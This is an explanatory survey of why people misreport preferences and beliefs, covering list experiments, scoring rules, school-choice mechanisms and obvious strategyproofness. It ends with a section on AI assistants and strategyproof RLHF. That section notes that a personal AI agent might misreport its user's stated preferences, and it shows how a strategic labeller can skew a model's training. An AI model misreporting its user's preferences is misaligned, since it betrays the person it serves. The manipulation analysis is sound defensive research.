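| Voter turnout | Overstated | +7 | −1 to 14 | 10 |
| Racial prejudice | Understated | +4 | −2 to 9 | 9 |
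| Religious prejudice | Understated | −1 | −7 to 4 | 12 |
| Prejudice about sexual orientation | Understated | −1 | −8 to 6 | 16 |

The results for authoritarian regimes fit the theory, since respondents there have the most to fear. Blair and colleagues were surprised to find no clear bias in questions about prejudice. Respondents may have been honest, or they may not have trusted the list to hide their answers. A list also can't reveal a prejudice that a respondent doesn't want to admit to herself. The results rule out average biases of 10 to 15 points on most topics, but smaller ones could easily go undetected.

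Blair and colleagues conclude that sensitivity explains at most a small part of the overreporting of turnout and that poor memory explains the rest, but their numbers don't establish this. Claimed turnout usually exceeds official turnout by 10 to 15 points, so an estimate of 7 points would explain about half of the gap or more, and the interval is compatible with anything from almost none of the gap to nearly all of it.

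### Naming a price when a random draw sets it

In 1964, Gordon Becker, Morris DeGroot and Jacob Marschak proposed a task that gives people a reason to state truthfully what something is worth to them. Some studies of hypothetical bias use it to obtain the cash figure. For a buyer, it works as follows.

1. She states the most she would pay for a mug.
2. The experimenter draws a price at random.
3. If the price is no higher than the amount she stated, she buys the mug at the drawn price. Otherwise she keeps her money.

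Her answer affects whether she buys but not what she pays. Suppose the mug is worth £6 to her, and every price from £0 to £10 is equally likely. If she says £4, she misses a bargain whenever the price falls between £4 and £6. If she says £8, she overpays whenever it falls between £6 and £8. If v is the true value and b is the amount she states, her expected loss in pounds is

(v − b)² / 20.

The loss is zero only when b equals v, so she does best by reporting honestly. But either of these £2 misreports costs her just 20p on average, so she has little incentive to work this out.

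In *Misconceptions and Game Form Recognition*, Cason and Plott (2014) tested the task with an item whose value to the subjects was already known. Subjects received a card that the experimenters would redeem for $2 and stated the lowest price at which they would sell it. The best answer was $2, but fewer than one in five subjects came close on their first attempt.

Cason and Plott argue that many subjects mistook the task for a different game, in which a seller receives the price she asks for instead of the price drawn. In that game, asking for more than $2 makes sense. If every price up to $6 were equally likely, a seller who asked for a would expect to earn

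a(1 − a/6) + 2(a/6),

which is highest when a is $4. A researcher who took her answer at face value would conclude that a $2 card was worth $4 to her.

Bull, Courty and colleagues (2019) broadly replicated these results in *Failure of the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism in inexperienced subjects*. The evidence that people get the task wrong is stronger than the evidence about why, because sellers could also ask a high price out of a habit of starting high, without having any definite idea of the rules.

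### Paying people for honest probabilities

Economists also need to know what people believe, for instance to learn whether families misjudge their chances at a school. *The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation* (Hossain and Okui, 2009) proposed a way to reward honest answers. The respondent can win a fixed prize, and her report changes only her chance of winning it. Under earlier rules, a report could change the amount of money at stake, so people who disliked risk had a reason to misreport their beliefs.

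Suppose a respondent has to say how likely it is that a hidden urn is red and not blue. If she reports a probability of q, she wins the prize with probability 1 − (1 − q)² if the urn is red and 1 − q² if it is blue. If the true probability of red is p, her overall chance of winning is

1 − p + p² − (q − p)².

Only the last term depends on her report, and it is zero when q equals p. The table shows the case where the true chance of red is 80%.

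| Reported chance of red | Chance of winning if red | Chance of winning if blue | Overall chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| 80% | 96% | 36% | 84% |
| 70% | 91% | 51% | 83% |
| 50% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested whether these incentives encourage honesty. They told students at the University of Pittsburgh the exact chance that an urn was red, such as 8 in 10, and asked them to report that chance, which only required repeating the number. Each student did this ten times, with a possible prize of $8. Every student was told that an accurate answer would give them the best chance of winning, but what else they learned about the rule differed between versions of the experiment. About 60 students took part in each version.

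| Information about the incentives | False reports | False reports when the true chance wasn't 50% |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the advice to be accurate | 21.7% | 20.3% |
| A description of the rule in words | 24.5% | 27.8% |
| The description and the exact chances of winning | 41.5% | 52.8% |
| The same, with a calculator for the overall chance | 32.5% | 39.8% |

Telling students the exact incentives nearly doubled the rate of false reports. In another version, students began without this information and learned their chances from feedback after each round. Their rate of false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two.

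Students who knew the exact incentives tended to move their reports towards 50%. One explained that reporting 50% gave a 75% chance of the prize whichever urn it was. When the true chance of a red urn is 80%, reporting 70% instead of 80% raises the chance of winning from 36% to 51% if the urn is blue, and lowers it only from 96% to 91% if the urn is red. This looks attractive to someone who forgets that red is four times as likely. It also lowers the overall chance of winning by only 1 percentage point, worth 8 cents.

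The calculator removed the pull towards 50% but not the high rate of false reports. Danz and colleagues estimate that 38% of the false reports made with full information, when the true chance wasn't 50%, came from the task itself, 25% from failure to combine the two chances correctly, and 37% from some other effect of the incentives. This division is rough, because some students may not have understood the calculator either. Others may have understood everything but liked having similar chances with both urns, and so reported according to the gamble they preferred rather than what they believed.

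### Testing whether incentives work on people

A payment rule is incentive compatible in theory if reporting honestly maximises what the theory assumes people want. Danz and colleagues propose that such a rule should also be behaviourally incentive compatible, meaning that its incentives lead real people to report honestly, and they suggest two minimum tests for this.

1. People who receive information about the incentives should report truthfully more often than people who don't.
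2. When people choose directly among the rewards, without a question about beliefs, most should choose the one that the theory says is best.

The binarized scoring rule failed both tests. For the second, 162 participants chose between pairs of lottery tickets like those in the table of winning chances. When the red ticket had a 20% chance of counting, at most three in ten participants chose the best pair, while 51% chose a pair with more even chances and 20% chose one with less even chances.

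Other popular rules have the same problem. Giving people information about the quadratic scoring rule, an older one, raised false reports from 26% to 39%. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2024) reviewed the evidence in *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* and concluded that the most popular ways of eliciting beliefs discourage truthful reports.

These errors could lead researchers to false conclusions. Danz and colleagues repeated a well-known experiment in which men were more confident than women of winning an arithmetic tournament. When participants were not given details of the incentives, men rated their chances 15 percentage points higher than women who had performed equally well. When participants were given the details, the gap was 4 points and could have been due to chance. A researcher with only the second result might have concluded that there was no gap. But each version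 had only about 70 participants, and the difference between the two gaps could also be due to chance. The urn experiments are much stronger evidence that the incentives distort reports.

Researchers could avoid the distortion by telling people to be honest and withholding the details of the payment. Danz and colleagues are uncomfortable with this solution because the incentives are supposed to make people honest. If people are honest only while they don't understand the incentives, the scheme relies on their trust in the researcher's advice.

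### Matching the remedy to the fault

A respondent may give a false answer because she is hiding her preference, misunderstands the task, or has no settled preference to report. The card and urn experiments isolate misunderstanding better than most studies, because respondents aren't embarrassed about the value of a $2 card and don't have to form an opinion about a probability printed on the screen.

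Privacy makes people more willing to reveal what they would otherwise hide. An interviewer can let them fill in the form themselves, drop it in a ballot box or listen to the questions through headphones. Unlike list experiments, these methods don't make the results less precise. But they mainly protect respondents from the interviewer and bystanders, so a list experiment may be better when people fear that the authorities will see the data. List experiments also make the question more complicated, and careless or confused respondents may give the wrong count.

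People who misunderstand the task need a simpler question or a chance to practise. More detail about the incentives may make things worse, as it did with the urns. When the researcher doesn't need an exact probability, Danz and colleagues suggest asking which outcome is most likely and paying people if they are right, or asking only whether a probability is above 30%. Payment may not be necessary. *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?* describes an experiment by Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon that compared several payment schemes with simple unpaid questions. Their results suggest the schemes' theoretical advantages do not always produce better data.

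A payment rule can't reveal a preference that doesn't exist. Someone who has never thought about wetlands can still name an exact price, and the random-price task will record it as her true value. Blair and colleagues assume that every respondent has a true answer, while Danz and colleagues question whether people hold exact probabilities at all. Respondents who haven't formed a preference may need information and time to think, and the form should let them give a range or say that they don't know.

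A researcher can tell the causes of misreporting apart by asking again under different conditions. If the answers change when the interviewer leaves the room, people were probably hiding something. If they improve after a practice round, the task was probably the problem. If they keep shifting with small changes in wording, the most honest answer a respondent can give may be a range, such as £10 to £60.

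## Why the rates differ, and what lowers them

The rates of misreporting in the cases so far run from 1.4% to 86%. Much of this range comes from differences in whom researchers counted and which misreports they could detect.

| Case | Rate | Out of | Misreport and method of detection | Can honesty hurt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Haven | 32% | Interviewed families who applied | Favourite not first; interviews against applications | Yes |
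| Cambridge | 15% | All applicants | Favourite not first; statistical estimate | Yes |
| Amsterdam | 8% | Surveyed students | Applied elsewhere than favourite; survey | Yes |
| Michigan, Boston mechanism | 72–86% | Subjects | List out of payment order | Yes |
| Michigan, deferred acceptance | 28–44% | Subjects | List out of payment order, ignoring schools below the district school | No |
| Colchester, deferred acceptance | 74% | 108 parents | Any of seven schools out of payment order | No |
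| US residency match | 5% strategic, 17% untruthful | 558 students | Self-report | Almost never |
| Residency game | 23% | 1,714 students | List out of payment order | No |
| Israel | 19.5% | 704 lists with an unfunded place | Funded version missing or too low | No |
| Hungary | 27% | About 214,000 lists with an unfunded place | Funded version missing or too low | No |
| Victoria | 35% | 2,915 applicants to full-fee courses | Subsidised version missing | No |
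| Mexico City | 22% | 134,706 students who named UNAM | Other school first; questionnaire | Almost never |
| Chile, colleges | 40% | 10,390 surveyed students with room on their lists | Favourite missing or not first; survey | No |
| Japan | 1.4–4.2% | All voters | Vote for a non-favourite; statistical estimate | Yes |
| Germany | 35% | Supporters of hopeless candidates | Candidate vote against list vote | Yes |
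| Britain | 39% | Respondents who would gain by deserting | Vote against party ratings | Yes |
| Urn experiment, full details of the incentives | 42% | Reports | Known probability | No |

Boston has no row, because its records reveal unwise lists but not untruthful ones.

The rows for Israel, Hungary and Victoria are fairly comparable. The rows for New Haven, Cambridge, Amsterdam, Mexico City and Chile all concern a favourite school or programme. Misreporting was not clearly rarer in the two places where honesty was safe, but the survey questions differed, and most of the Chilean students who misreported had left out a programme that would never have admitted them. The Japanese rate covers all voters, while the German and British rates cover only people with a reason not to vote for their favourite, so these rates are weak evidence of which country's voters are more strategic.

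The two Michigan rows allow the cleanest comparison because the students came from the same university and faced the same payments, and only the rules and some of the scoring differed. Such experiments are also the best way to learn why people misreport when honesty is safe, because removing a real cause should lower the rate. Rees-Jones and Shorrer list eight possible causes, from overconfidence to half-formed preferences, and note that economists have not settled on any of them.

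### Reasoning case by case

Under most strategyproof rules, a person can see that honesty is best only by working through what others might do. In a sealed-bid second-price auction, for example, everyone bids secretly, and the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Someone who values the prize at $10 should bid $10. If she bids $11 instead, the result changes only when the highest rival bid is between $10 and $11, and she then pays more than the prize is worth to her. To see this, she has to compare her two bids against each possible rival bid. If she considers only the possible outcomes of each bid, $11 looks attractive, because it might win the prize for $3, while $10 might win nothing.

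In an ascending clock auction, the price rises until only one bidder remains. Suppose a bidder values the item at $10. If the price is $8, quitting gets her nothing, and staying in until $10 can't leave her worse off than that. If the price is $12, the best she can do by staying is avoid a loss. She can work this out without thinking about the other bidders.

Li (2017), in *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, turned this difference into a definition. A mechanism is obviously strategyproof if the worst result of honesty is at least as good as the best result of any deviation, judged from the point where the two part. Let h be the honest strategy and d a deviation. Wherever someone following h would first act differently from someone following d, the definition requires

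lowest possible u(h) ≥ highest possible u(d),

where the lowest and highest values cover everything that other people and chance might do from then on. Ordinary strategyproofness compares h and d while holding everyone else's behaviour fixed. The new condition compares honesty at its unluckiest with deviation at its luckiest, so it is much harder to meet.

Whether a serial dictatorship is obviously strategyproof depends on how people report their preferences. If everyone submits a list in advance, a person who ranks her second choice first might get it, while an honest list might get her only her third choice. The best result of lying is better than the worst result of honesty, so this version is strategyproof but not obviously so. If people instead take turns picking from what is left, each can see her options and has no reason to pick anything but her favorite, so that version is obviously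 strategyproof.

Li tested three such pairs in 2015 with 144 Ohio State University students in groups of four. In the auctions, the students bid for money prizes worth different amounts to each bidder. One pair of auctions added an unfamiliar rule so that students couldn't rely on past experience: the winner had to beat the second-highest bid by a random amount of up to $3. In the serial dictatorships, the students competed for four cash prizes whose values they could all see. The price error in the table is the average gap between the second-highest bid and the second-highest value, which would be zero if everyone bid honestly.

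| | Sealed bids or lists | Clock or turns |
|---|---|---|
| Price error, rounds 1–5 | $8.04 | $3.19 |
| Price error, rounds 6–10 | $4.99 | $1.77 |
| Price error with the unfamiliar rule, rounds 1–5 | $3.99 | $1.83 |
| Price error with the unfamiliar rule, rounds 6–10 | $3.69 | $1.29 |
| Serial dictatorships with the wrong outcome, ten rounds | 36% | 7% |
| Serial dictatorships with the wrong outcome, one round for higher stakes | 40% | 8% |

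These errors are large, given that the winner of an ordinary auction would have made an average profit of about $4 if everyone had bid honestly. The last row comes from a later experiment with 404 subjects and prizes of up to $15. Subjects who submitted a wrong list lost an average of $2.30.

The serial dictatorship figures understate how much individual error rates differ between submitting lists and taking turns. They count errors by group of four, so they miss the many wrong lists that did not change the outcome. In the ten-round version, 29% of lists were wrong. When people take turns, every wrong pick changes the outcome, so if each faulty game contained one wrong pick, about 2% of picks were wrong.

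### What the clock changes

*Designing Simple Mechanisms* (2024) points out that the economist William Vickrey made the standard argument for honest bids in a sealed second-price auction by first reasoning about an ascending auction and then arguing that the sealed version was equivalent. Laboratory subjects quickly learn to bid truthfully in the ascending version, but make large and lasting mistakes in the sealed one.

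The clock may help for a reason other than obviousness. Zhang (2026), in *Recognizing Dominance through Local Improvement*, argues that people find it easier to compare two options that are close together. Suppose a bidder values the prize at $3.50, bids must be in whole dollars, and a tie means no sale. Her best bid is $4. To see that $4 beats $7, she has to consider rival bids of $4, $5 and $6, but to see that it beats $5, she only has to consider a rival bid of $4. If she starts at $7 and keeps asking whether one dollar less would be better, she arrives at $4 without making the harder comparison. In a clock auction, she makes this kind of close comparison at every price, when she chooses between quitting now and staying for one more step.

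Li's experiment can't separate the two explanations, because the clock auction is obviously strategyproof and also invites step-by-step comparison. Zhang draws on a later experiment that did separate them. Some subjects submitted sealed bids and then watched a clock play the bids out. They could no longer act, so the auction was not obviously strategyproof. Yet watching the clock removed about half the difference in errors between the sealed-bid auction and the ordinary clock auction. Letting people bid live removed another 12% of the difference, which could be due to chance, and showing them when rivals dropped out removed almost 40%.

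Obviousness did seem to matter at first. In the first few rounds, subjects who bid live on a clock made much smaller errors than those who submitted sealed bids, including those who then watched a clock. Most people go through a school or college match only once or twice, so early rounds may be the better guide to how they would behave. But when the same subjects later moved to an auction with an unfamiliar rule, live bidding gave them no advantage, even at the start.

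Li's definition also leaves out other kinds of difficulty, so a mechanism can be obviously strategyproof and still present people with a choice they find hard. As Li acknowledges, giving the correct answers is an obviously dominant strategy in any multiple-choice mathematics quiz, even when the questions are hard.

A school district usually can't adopt this remedy in full. Li proved that no obviously strategyproof mechanism reproduces top trading cycles with three or more people. Itai Ashlagi and Yannai Gonczarowski proved that for some school priorities, none reproduces deferred acceptance either. Districts that want to keep these outcomes have to find another way to help families see that honesty is their best strategy, such as explaining the rules better.

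### Explaining the rules, or what follows from them

A typical explanation of deferred acceptance follows the applications from round to round. An applicant can understand every step and still not see why she should report her preferences honestly. Peter Katuščák and Thomas Kittsteiner proposed an explanation that makes the reason clear.

1. The other applicants' lists and the schools' priorities determine which schools would admit you. Your own list plays no part in this.
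2. You get whichever of those schools is highest on your list.

In the example with Ann, Ben and Cam, school A is closed to Ann because Ben wants it and has the highest priority there. Schools B and C are open to her. Her list can't change this, and only determines which of the two she gets. Once she sees that, she can see that the only difference a false list could make is to get her the worse one.

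*Complexity Beyond Incentives* (Hakimov and Khanna, 2025) cites Katuščák and Kittsteiner's finding that simplifying the explanation of a mechanism increased truthful reporting. It also cites Gonczarowski, Heffetz and Thomas, who found that people behave differently when a description makes strategyproofness easy to see.

Telling people what follows from the rules may be enough to reduce misreporting. Hermstrüwer (2025), in *Procedural Information as a “Game Changer” in School Choice*, reports an experiment with 235 people in groups of five, who competed for five seats at four universities and all preferred the universities in the same order. Some received a detailed explanation of the rules with examples, some received only strategic advice, and some received both. Under deferred acceptance, the advice was that they would never do better by ranking the universities differently from their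 true preferences, whatever the others did.

Subjects who knew only the rules were about equally truthful under deferred acceptance and the Boston mechanism. The advice made subjects much more truthful under deferred acceptance, whether or not they also saw the rules. About 30% of groups reached a stable assignment with the rules alone, compared with 100% with the advice alone and 87.5% with both. Each figure comes from about eight groups, so a single group could account for the difference between the last two, but the rise from 30% is too large to dismiss.

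These subjects may have followed the advice without understanding why it was right. Those who received only the advice didn't know the procedure, so they couldn't have worked out why.

Hermstrüwer told subjects using the Boston mechanism which misreports might help them. This made them less likely to report their preferences truthfully, but no more likely to use the misreports that theory recommends. Advice to be honest is easier to follow than advice that depends on a person's priority and on what others do. Rees-Jones and Shorrer consider such simple, trustworthy advice a major advantage of strategyproof rules, even though people don't always follow it.

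### Advice and distrust

Pablo Guillen and Rustamdjan Hakimov studied students who ranked real topics under top trading cycles. According to Hermstrüwer's summary of their 2018 results, students were more truthful when advised that honesty was best, and less truthful when given a description of how the mechanism worked. A published table, which seems to list this experiment under the wrong authors, gives truthful rates of 90% with the advice alone, 76% with both the advice and the description, and 59% with the description alone. The description may have given students ideas for strategies they would not otherwise have considered.

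An earlier laboratory experiment by Guillen and Alexander Hing had less encouraging results. Subjects ranked schools under top trading cycles after receiving correct advice, wrong advice, both or none.

| Advice | Truthful lists |
|---|---|
| None | 73% |
| Correct | 50% |
| Mixed | 42% |
| Wrong | 28% |

By these figures, subjects who received no advice were the most truthful, so Hermstrüwer's description of the experiment as one in which correct advice increased honesty is true only in comparison with wrong advice. Perhaps any advice suggested to subjects that the task called for a strategy. Correct advice worked better in a 2015 experiment by Zhu on deferred acceptance, where the truthful rate was 81% with advice and 25% without it in one market, and 69% and 53% in another. Advisers therefore can't assume that a correct message will help, and should test its wording first.

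People also have reasons to doubt what organisers tell them. Li mentions Google advertising material that appeared to imply its ad auction was strategyproof, when it wasn't. Rees-Jones and Shorrer note that organisers of the early residency match claimed it was strategyproof for students, although hospitals were proposing at the time. Distrust seems to matter less in today's residency match than it did among the parents in Denver and New Orleans who kept their lists short.

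Obviously strategyproof mechanisms also offer some protection here. Li proves that they produce exactly the outcomes an organiser could achieve by making each participant a promise she could check herself. Someone who picks from the remaining prizes can see that she received her pick, whereas someone who submits a list has to trust that the organiser processed everyone's list as promised.

### Fear of disappointment

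Some people may understand the rules and still misreport their preferences to avoid getting their hopes up. Vincent Meisner and Jonas von Wangenheim develop this explanation in *Loss aversion in strategy-proof school-choice mechanisms*. They assume that people compare the school they get with the schools they might have got, and that a disappointment hurts more than an equally large pleasant surprise feels good.

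Suppose a student values her dream school at 10 and a safe school at 6. The safe school is certain to admit her, and the dream school has a 10% chance of admitting her. If she cares only about where she ends up, listing the dream school first is worth 6.4 on average, and leaving it out is worth 6. Now suppose each point of pleasant surprise adds 1 to her well-being and each point of disappointment takes away 3.

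1. With a probability of 90%, she gets the safe school. She had a 10% hope of something 4 points better, so her disappointment is 0.4 points, and it costs her 1.2.
2. With a probability of 10%, she gets the dream school. She had expected something 4 points worse with a probability of 90%, so her pleasant surprise is worth 3.6.
3. On average, these feelings change her result by 0.1 × 3.6 − 0.9 × 1.2, or −0.72.

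The honest list is now worth only 5.68, so she does better by leaving the dream school out and getting 6 without any feelings of loss. More generally, let p be her chance at the dream school, d the difference in value between the two schools, and L the extra weight she puts on disappointment, which is 2 here. Listing the dream school changes her expected well-being by

pd − Lp(1 − p)d.

This is negative whenever L(1 − p) is greater than 1. With L equal to 2, she should skip the dream school if her chance of admission is below 50% and list it if her chance is higher. If her chance were 80%, the honest list would be worth 7.92.

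The theory fits the finding that applicants with low priority misreport more often. It also rules out some false lists. If a student's true order is 1-2-3-4 and she puts her second choice first, the theory allows 2-1-3-4 but not 2-1-4-3, because swapping the last two schools doesn't protect her from anything. The most common wrong list in Li's serial dictatorships was 2-1-3-4, but someone who mistook the procedure for the Boston mechanism might submit that list too.

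If disappointment drives misreporting, a strategyproof mechanism can still put students who fear rejection at a disadvantage. Such a student may leave an elite school off her list even though it would have admitted her, and the seat then goes to a weaker student who is less afraid. Meisner and von Wangenheim suggest having people choose in sequence, which also removes most of the uncertainty. Li tested this remedy, and its success supports both explanations.

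Bnaya Dreyfuss, Ori Heffetz and Matthew Rabin independently developed a similar theory, which fit existing experimental data better than the standard theory did. However, the better fit doesn't rule out the possibility that subjects misunderstood the mechanism.

An online experiment in 2021 removed most opportunities for misunderstanding. Its 421 subjects, mostly students in Aachen, ranked two institutes, one worth €10 and the other €4. Each subject was certain to get one of the two and had no visible competitors. The experimenters told subjects the exact probability that only the €10 institute would have a position, that only the €4 institute would, or that both would, in which case the subject got whichever she had ranked higher.

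| | Only the €10 institute | Only the €4 institute | Both | Ranked the €4 institute first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced version | 40% | 50% | 10% | 3.8% |
| Long-shot version | 5% | 85% | 10% | 7.5% |

In both versions, ranking the better institute first raised the chance of getting it by 10 percentage points, but in the long-shot version it also made disappointment noticeably more likely. The formula implies that people should misreport in the long-shot version if L is above 1.25, and in the balanced version only if L is above 10. The student in the example, whose L is 2, would misreport only in the long-shot version.

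The difference in misreporting was 3.7 percentage points, small enough to be due to chance, though the data are also compatible with a true effect of up to about 8 points. The experimenters chose probabilities that should produce nearly the largest possible effect, so disappointment probably explains only a small part of the misreporting in laboratory matches, where 14% to 75% of subjects typically misreport. Rees-Jones and Skowronek tested the same idea on medical students and also found no measurable effect.

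We can't learn from these experiments how people feel about a real rejection. In the theory, losing €6 and losing a dream school differ only in size, but someone who hardly minds losing €6 may still make an effort to avoid losing a dream school.

### Habits from competitive settings and misjudged chances

Avoiding long shots is often wise outside strategyproof matches. Someone who spends weeks pursuing a job she is unlikely to get may find that the other vacancies have gone. Rees-Jones and Shorrer recount that even in the residency match, the first procedure announced could hurt a student who gave a high rank to a hospital that was unlikely to take him. The organisers changed the procedure after people noticed.

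Applicants may carry this habit over from the Boston mechanism to deferred acceptance. Hermstrüwer's experiment is consistent with this, since subjects who received only the rules were no more truthful under one mechanism than the other. Many subjects in Tokyo also submitted an ordinary list under the reversed mechanisms.

In the Aachen experiment, nobody could end up without a position, which removed the danger that makes the habit sensible, and a quiz pointed this out to subjects before they chose. Under 4% of them misreported in the balanced version, far fewer than in most laboratory matches. But the experiment also had no priorities, rival applicants or long lists, so its low rate can't show that habit is the main cause of misreporting elsewhere.

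The Hungarian funding cut, the Chilean risk warnings and experiments with randomly assigned priorities provide better evidence that beliefs about admission affect the lists students submit. Correcting a student's beliefs may persuade her to list a school she had thought was out of reach, but it won't teach her that ranking schools honestly can't hurt her chances. It may even lead her to strategize more, as subjects did in some experiments when they learned more about their competitors.

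### Ranking 27 programmes

All these explanations assume that people can rank their preferences if they want to. Hakimov and Khanna tested this assumption with 810 students at Wuhan University, in groups of 27 who competed for 27 university programmes with one seat each. Each programme combined one of three universities, one of three fields and one of three tuition fees.

Each student received a formula for scoring the programmes and a calculator that could score them one at a time. She had to work out the ranking herself, rather than copy it from a payment table. Sometimes the university mattered far more than the field, and the field far more than the fee, so she could sort by university, then field, then fee. At other times the three had similar weights and she had to trade them off. In the most complicated version, the importance of the fee also depended on the university.

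The students played 12 rounds, and Hakimov and Khanna paid them for one round chosen at random. In four of the five versions of the experiment, a serial dictatorship assigned the programmes in order of random exam marks. A student earned 160 yuan for her best programme and 5 yuan less for each step down, to a minimum of 30. In the fifth version, students ranked all 27 programmes without competing for them, and earned more the closer their list came to the true order.

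The table shows how often a student's report picked the best programme among those left at her turn. For the students who did not compete, Hakimov and Khanna simulated turns in random order. The last column gives the share of students with justified envy.

| Task | One feature at a time | Trade-offs | Fee depends on university | All rounds | Justified envy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full list, paid for accuracy | 92% | 68% | 70% | 77% | 23% |
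| Full list, serial dictatorship | 64% | 50% | 54% | 56% | 44% |
| Three short rankings with weights | 58% | 47% | 45% | 50% | 50% |
| Three short rankings | 65% | 40% | 38% | 48% | 52% |
| One choice at a time | 92% | 86% | 75% | 84% | 16% |

Students made many errors even when accuracy was all that mattered, especially when they had to make trade-offs. Some untruthful lists in real matches may therefore be failed attempts at honest ones. Applicants in China can face hundreds of combinations of university and major, with no formula for ranking them.

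On average, students put 37% of all pairs of programmes in the wrong order under the serial dictatorship, compared with 11% when they were paid for accuracy, even though each wrongly ordered pair cost those paid for accuracy less than half a yuan. Hakimov and Khanna attribute the extra errors to the way people respond to the mechanism's incentives. People may misunderstand the incentives or fear disappointment.

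The results for the short rankings support this. Students ranked the three universities, the three fields and the three fees separately, and a computer combined the answers. When one feature mattered far more than the next, a student could report her preferences perfectly by putting three short lists in order. Only 65% of these reports led to the right programme, compared with 92% when students ranked all 27 programmes for accuracy, so the length of the list can't explain the gap.

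Saving effort might explain some of the misreporting. A student with a middling mark could reasonably guess that her top few programmes would be gone and that she would never need the bottom ones, and so rank both carelessly. Students with marks from 31 to 70 picked the right programme only 44% to 50% of the time, compared with about 77% for students with the highest marks and 70% for those with the lowest. Hakimov and Khanna think students in the middle were the most tempted to strategize. But these students also had the hardest task, because those at the top mainly needed to get their first choice right, and those at the bottom had few programmes left to choose from.

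Students did best when they took turns choosing from the remaining programmes. They chose correctly 84% of the time, more often than students who were paid only to rank programmes accurately. Obvious strategyproofness can't explain this difference, because the accuracy group had no reason to strategize. Shorter menus seem to be the reason. When more than 25 programmes remained, students who took turns were less likely to choose the best one than the accuracy group was to rank it first, but they improved as the menu shrank.

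In Li's serial dictatorships, by contrast, subjects could see the cash value of all four prizes, so the difficulty of ranking them can hardly explain why so many lists were wrong. Taking turns seems to help both by making it clear that honesty is safe and by giving people fewer options to compare.

Taking turns also led to better assignments. Errors cost students 8.8% of their possible earnings when they submitted full lists, and 1.9% when they took turns.

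Short rankings are a popular alternative to a full list. In January 2025, 23 of China's 31 provinces required college applicants to rank universities first, then majors within each. Someone who would rather study law at her second-favourite university than history at her favourite can't always say so on such a form. Hakimov and Khanna found that short rankings did not clearly improve accuracy even when they suited students' preferences, and generally lowered it when they didn't. They recommend a full list when a mechanism has to collect everyone's preferences at once.

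In a national match, hundreds of thousands of people can't easily choose one after another. Organisers in France, Tunisia and Inner Mongolia have instead used staged procedures that let applicants respond as places fill. An applicant who learns that her first choice is full no longer has to decide where to rank it, and she has fewer programmes left to compare.

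## AI systems that elicit or report people's preferences

People can use AI systems to make decisions with others in two ways. A group assistant asks several people what they want and then acts for all of them, for example by booking one restaurant for eight friends. A personal agent works for one person and passes her preferences on to a mechanism or to other people's agents. People can misreport to either kind of system, and a personal agent can also misreport its user's preferences even when she stated them honestly.

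Most research on these systems consists of proofs and simulations. Human subjects took part in a laboratory test of a course allocation system, which didn't yet use AI, and in some economic games against language models.

### Learning what a group wants by watching it work

Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, describe the problem of assisting a group as a game. In an ordinary assistance game, a robot tries to get one person what she values, which it has to learn from her behaviour. In the multi-principal version, the robot learns from several people, who may want very different things.

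An earlier paper with the same main title, *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (2020), explains why people might mislead the robot. Each person first does some of the work herself while the robot watches, and then the robot works alone. Her total payoff is

α × (value of her own work to her) + (value of the robot's work to her),

where α is the weight she puts on the first phase. If α is small, she may work in a way that doesn't suit her in order to influence what the robot does later. Her behaviour is then a misreport, just as a false list would be.

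Suppose Lou and four neighbours each plant their own plot. A robot then plants a shared plot with whichever crop the most people planted, choosing at random if there is a tie. Lou values a plot of tomatoes at 10, beans at 8 and flowers at 0. Two neighbours have planted beans and two have planted flowers. If Lou plants tomatoes, the robot chooses between beans and flowers at random, so the shared plot is worth 4 to her on average. If she plants beans, the shared plot is worth 8. By planting beans, she gains 4 on the shared plot and loses 2 on her own, so she is better off unless she gives her own plot more than twice as much weight as the shared one.

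When α is small enough, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies to the robot. Someone can then sometimes gain by misrepresenting their preferences, unless one person decides, there are only two possible courses of action, or a lottery chooses between rules of these two kinds.

Fickinger and colleagues avoid the problem by requiring the game to be "collegial", meaning that people get a large enough share of the benefits through their own work. People then lose more than they gain by pretending to have other preferences, so their work reveals what they want. The researchers prove that this can make honesty the best strategy without giving one person control of the result or limiting the choice to two outcomes.

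The share must be larger when people's preferences are weaker. If Lou only slightly preferred tomatoes to beans, she would lose almost nothing by planting beans, so her own plot would have to be very large to deter her from misreporting. The condition is more realistic for people who work alongside a robot than for friends who ask an assistant to book a restaurant, because the friends do almost none of the work themselves.

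### Training on feedback from people who disagree

Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback. People called labellers compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains the model to produce the kind they prefer. If the labellers disagree, each may gain by exaggerating their preferences.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives a numerical example with two labellers. To illustrate, suppose one cares only about humour and the other only about accuracy.

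| | Humour | Accuracy | Value to first labeller | Value to second labeller | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Answer B | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |

A system that maximises the total value chooses answer A. But if the first labeller makes his comparisons as if he disliked accuracy as much as he likes humour, the system estimates that A is worth 0 to him and B is worth 0.75. B then appears to have the higher total, by 0.75 to 0.5, so the system chooses B. He gains 0.25 and the other labeller loses 0.5.

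Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that two existing training methods can be manipulated. Under one of them, a single strategic labeller can, in the worst case, make the trained system almost arbitrarily bad by claiming strong feelings about a quality that nobody cares about.

Full strategyproofness can also reduce the total value a method achieves. Kleine Buening and colleagues use the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem to show that with k labellers, any strategyproof method may achieve as little as 1/k of the best possible total value. They therefore propose a method that is only approximately strategyproof.

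1. From each labeller's comparisons, estimate how much weight she puts on each quality, with a margin of error.
2. For each quality, take the median of the labellers' weights.
3. Train the system to do as well as possible under the least favourable medians that the margins of error allow.

Exaggeration has little effect on a median. If three labellers give humour weights of −1, 2 and 3, and the third exaggerates hers to 300, the average rises from 1.3 to 100.3 but the median stays at 2.

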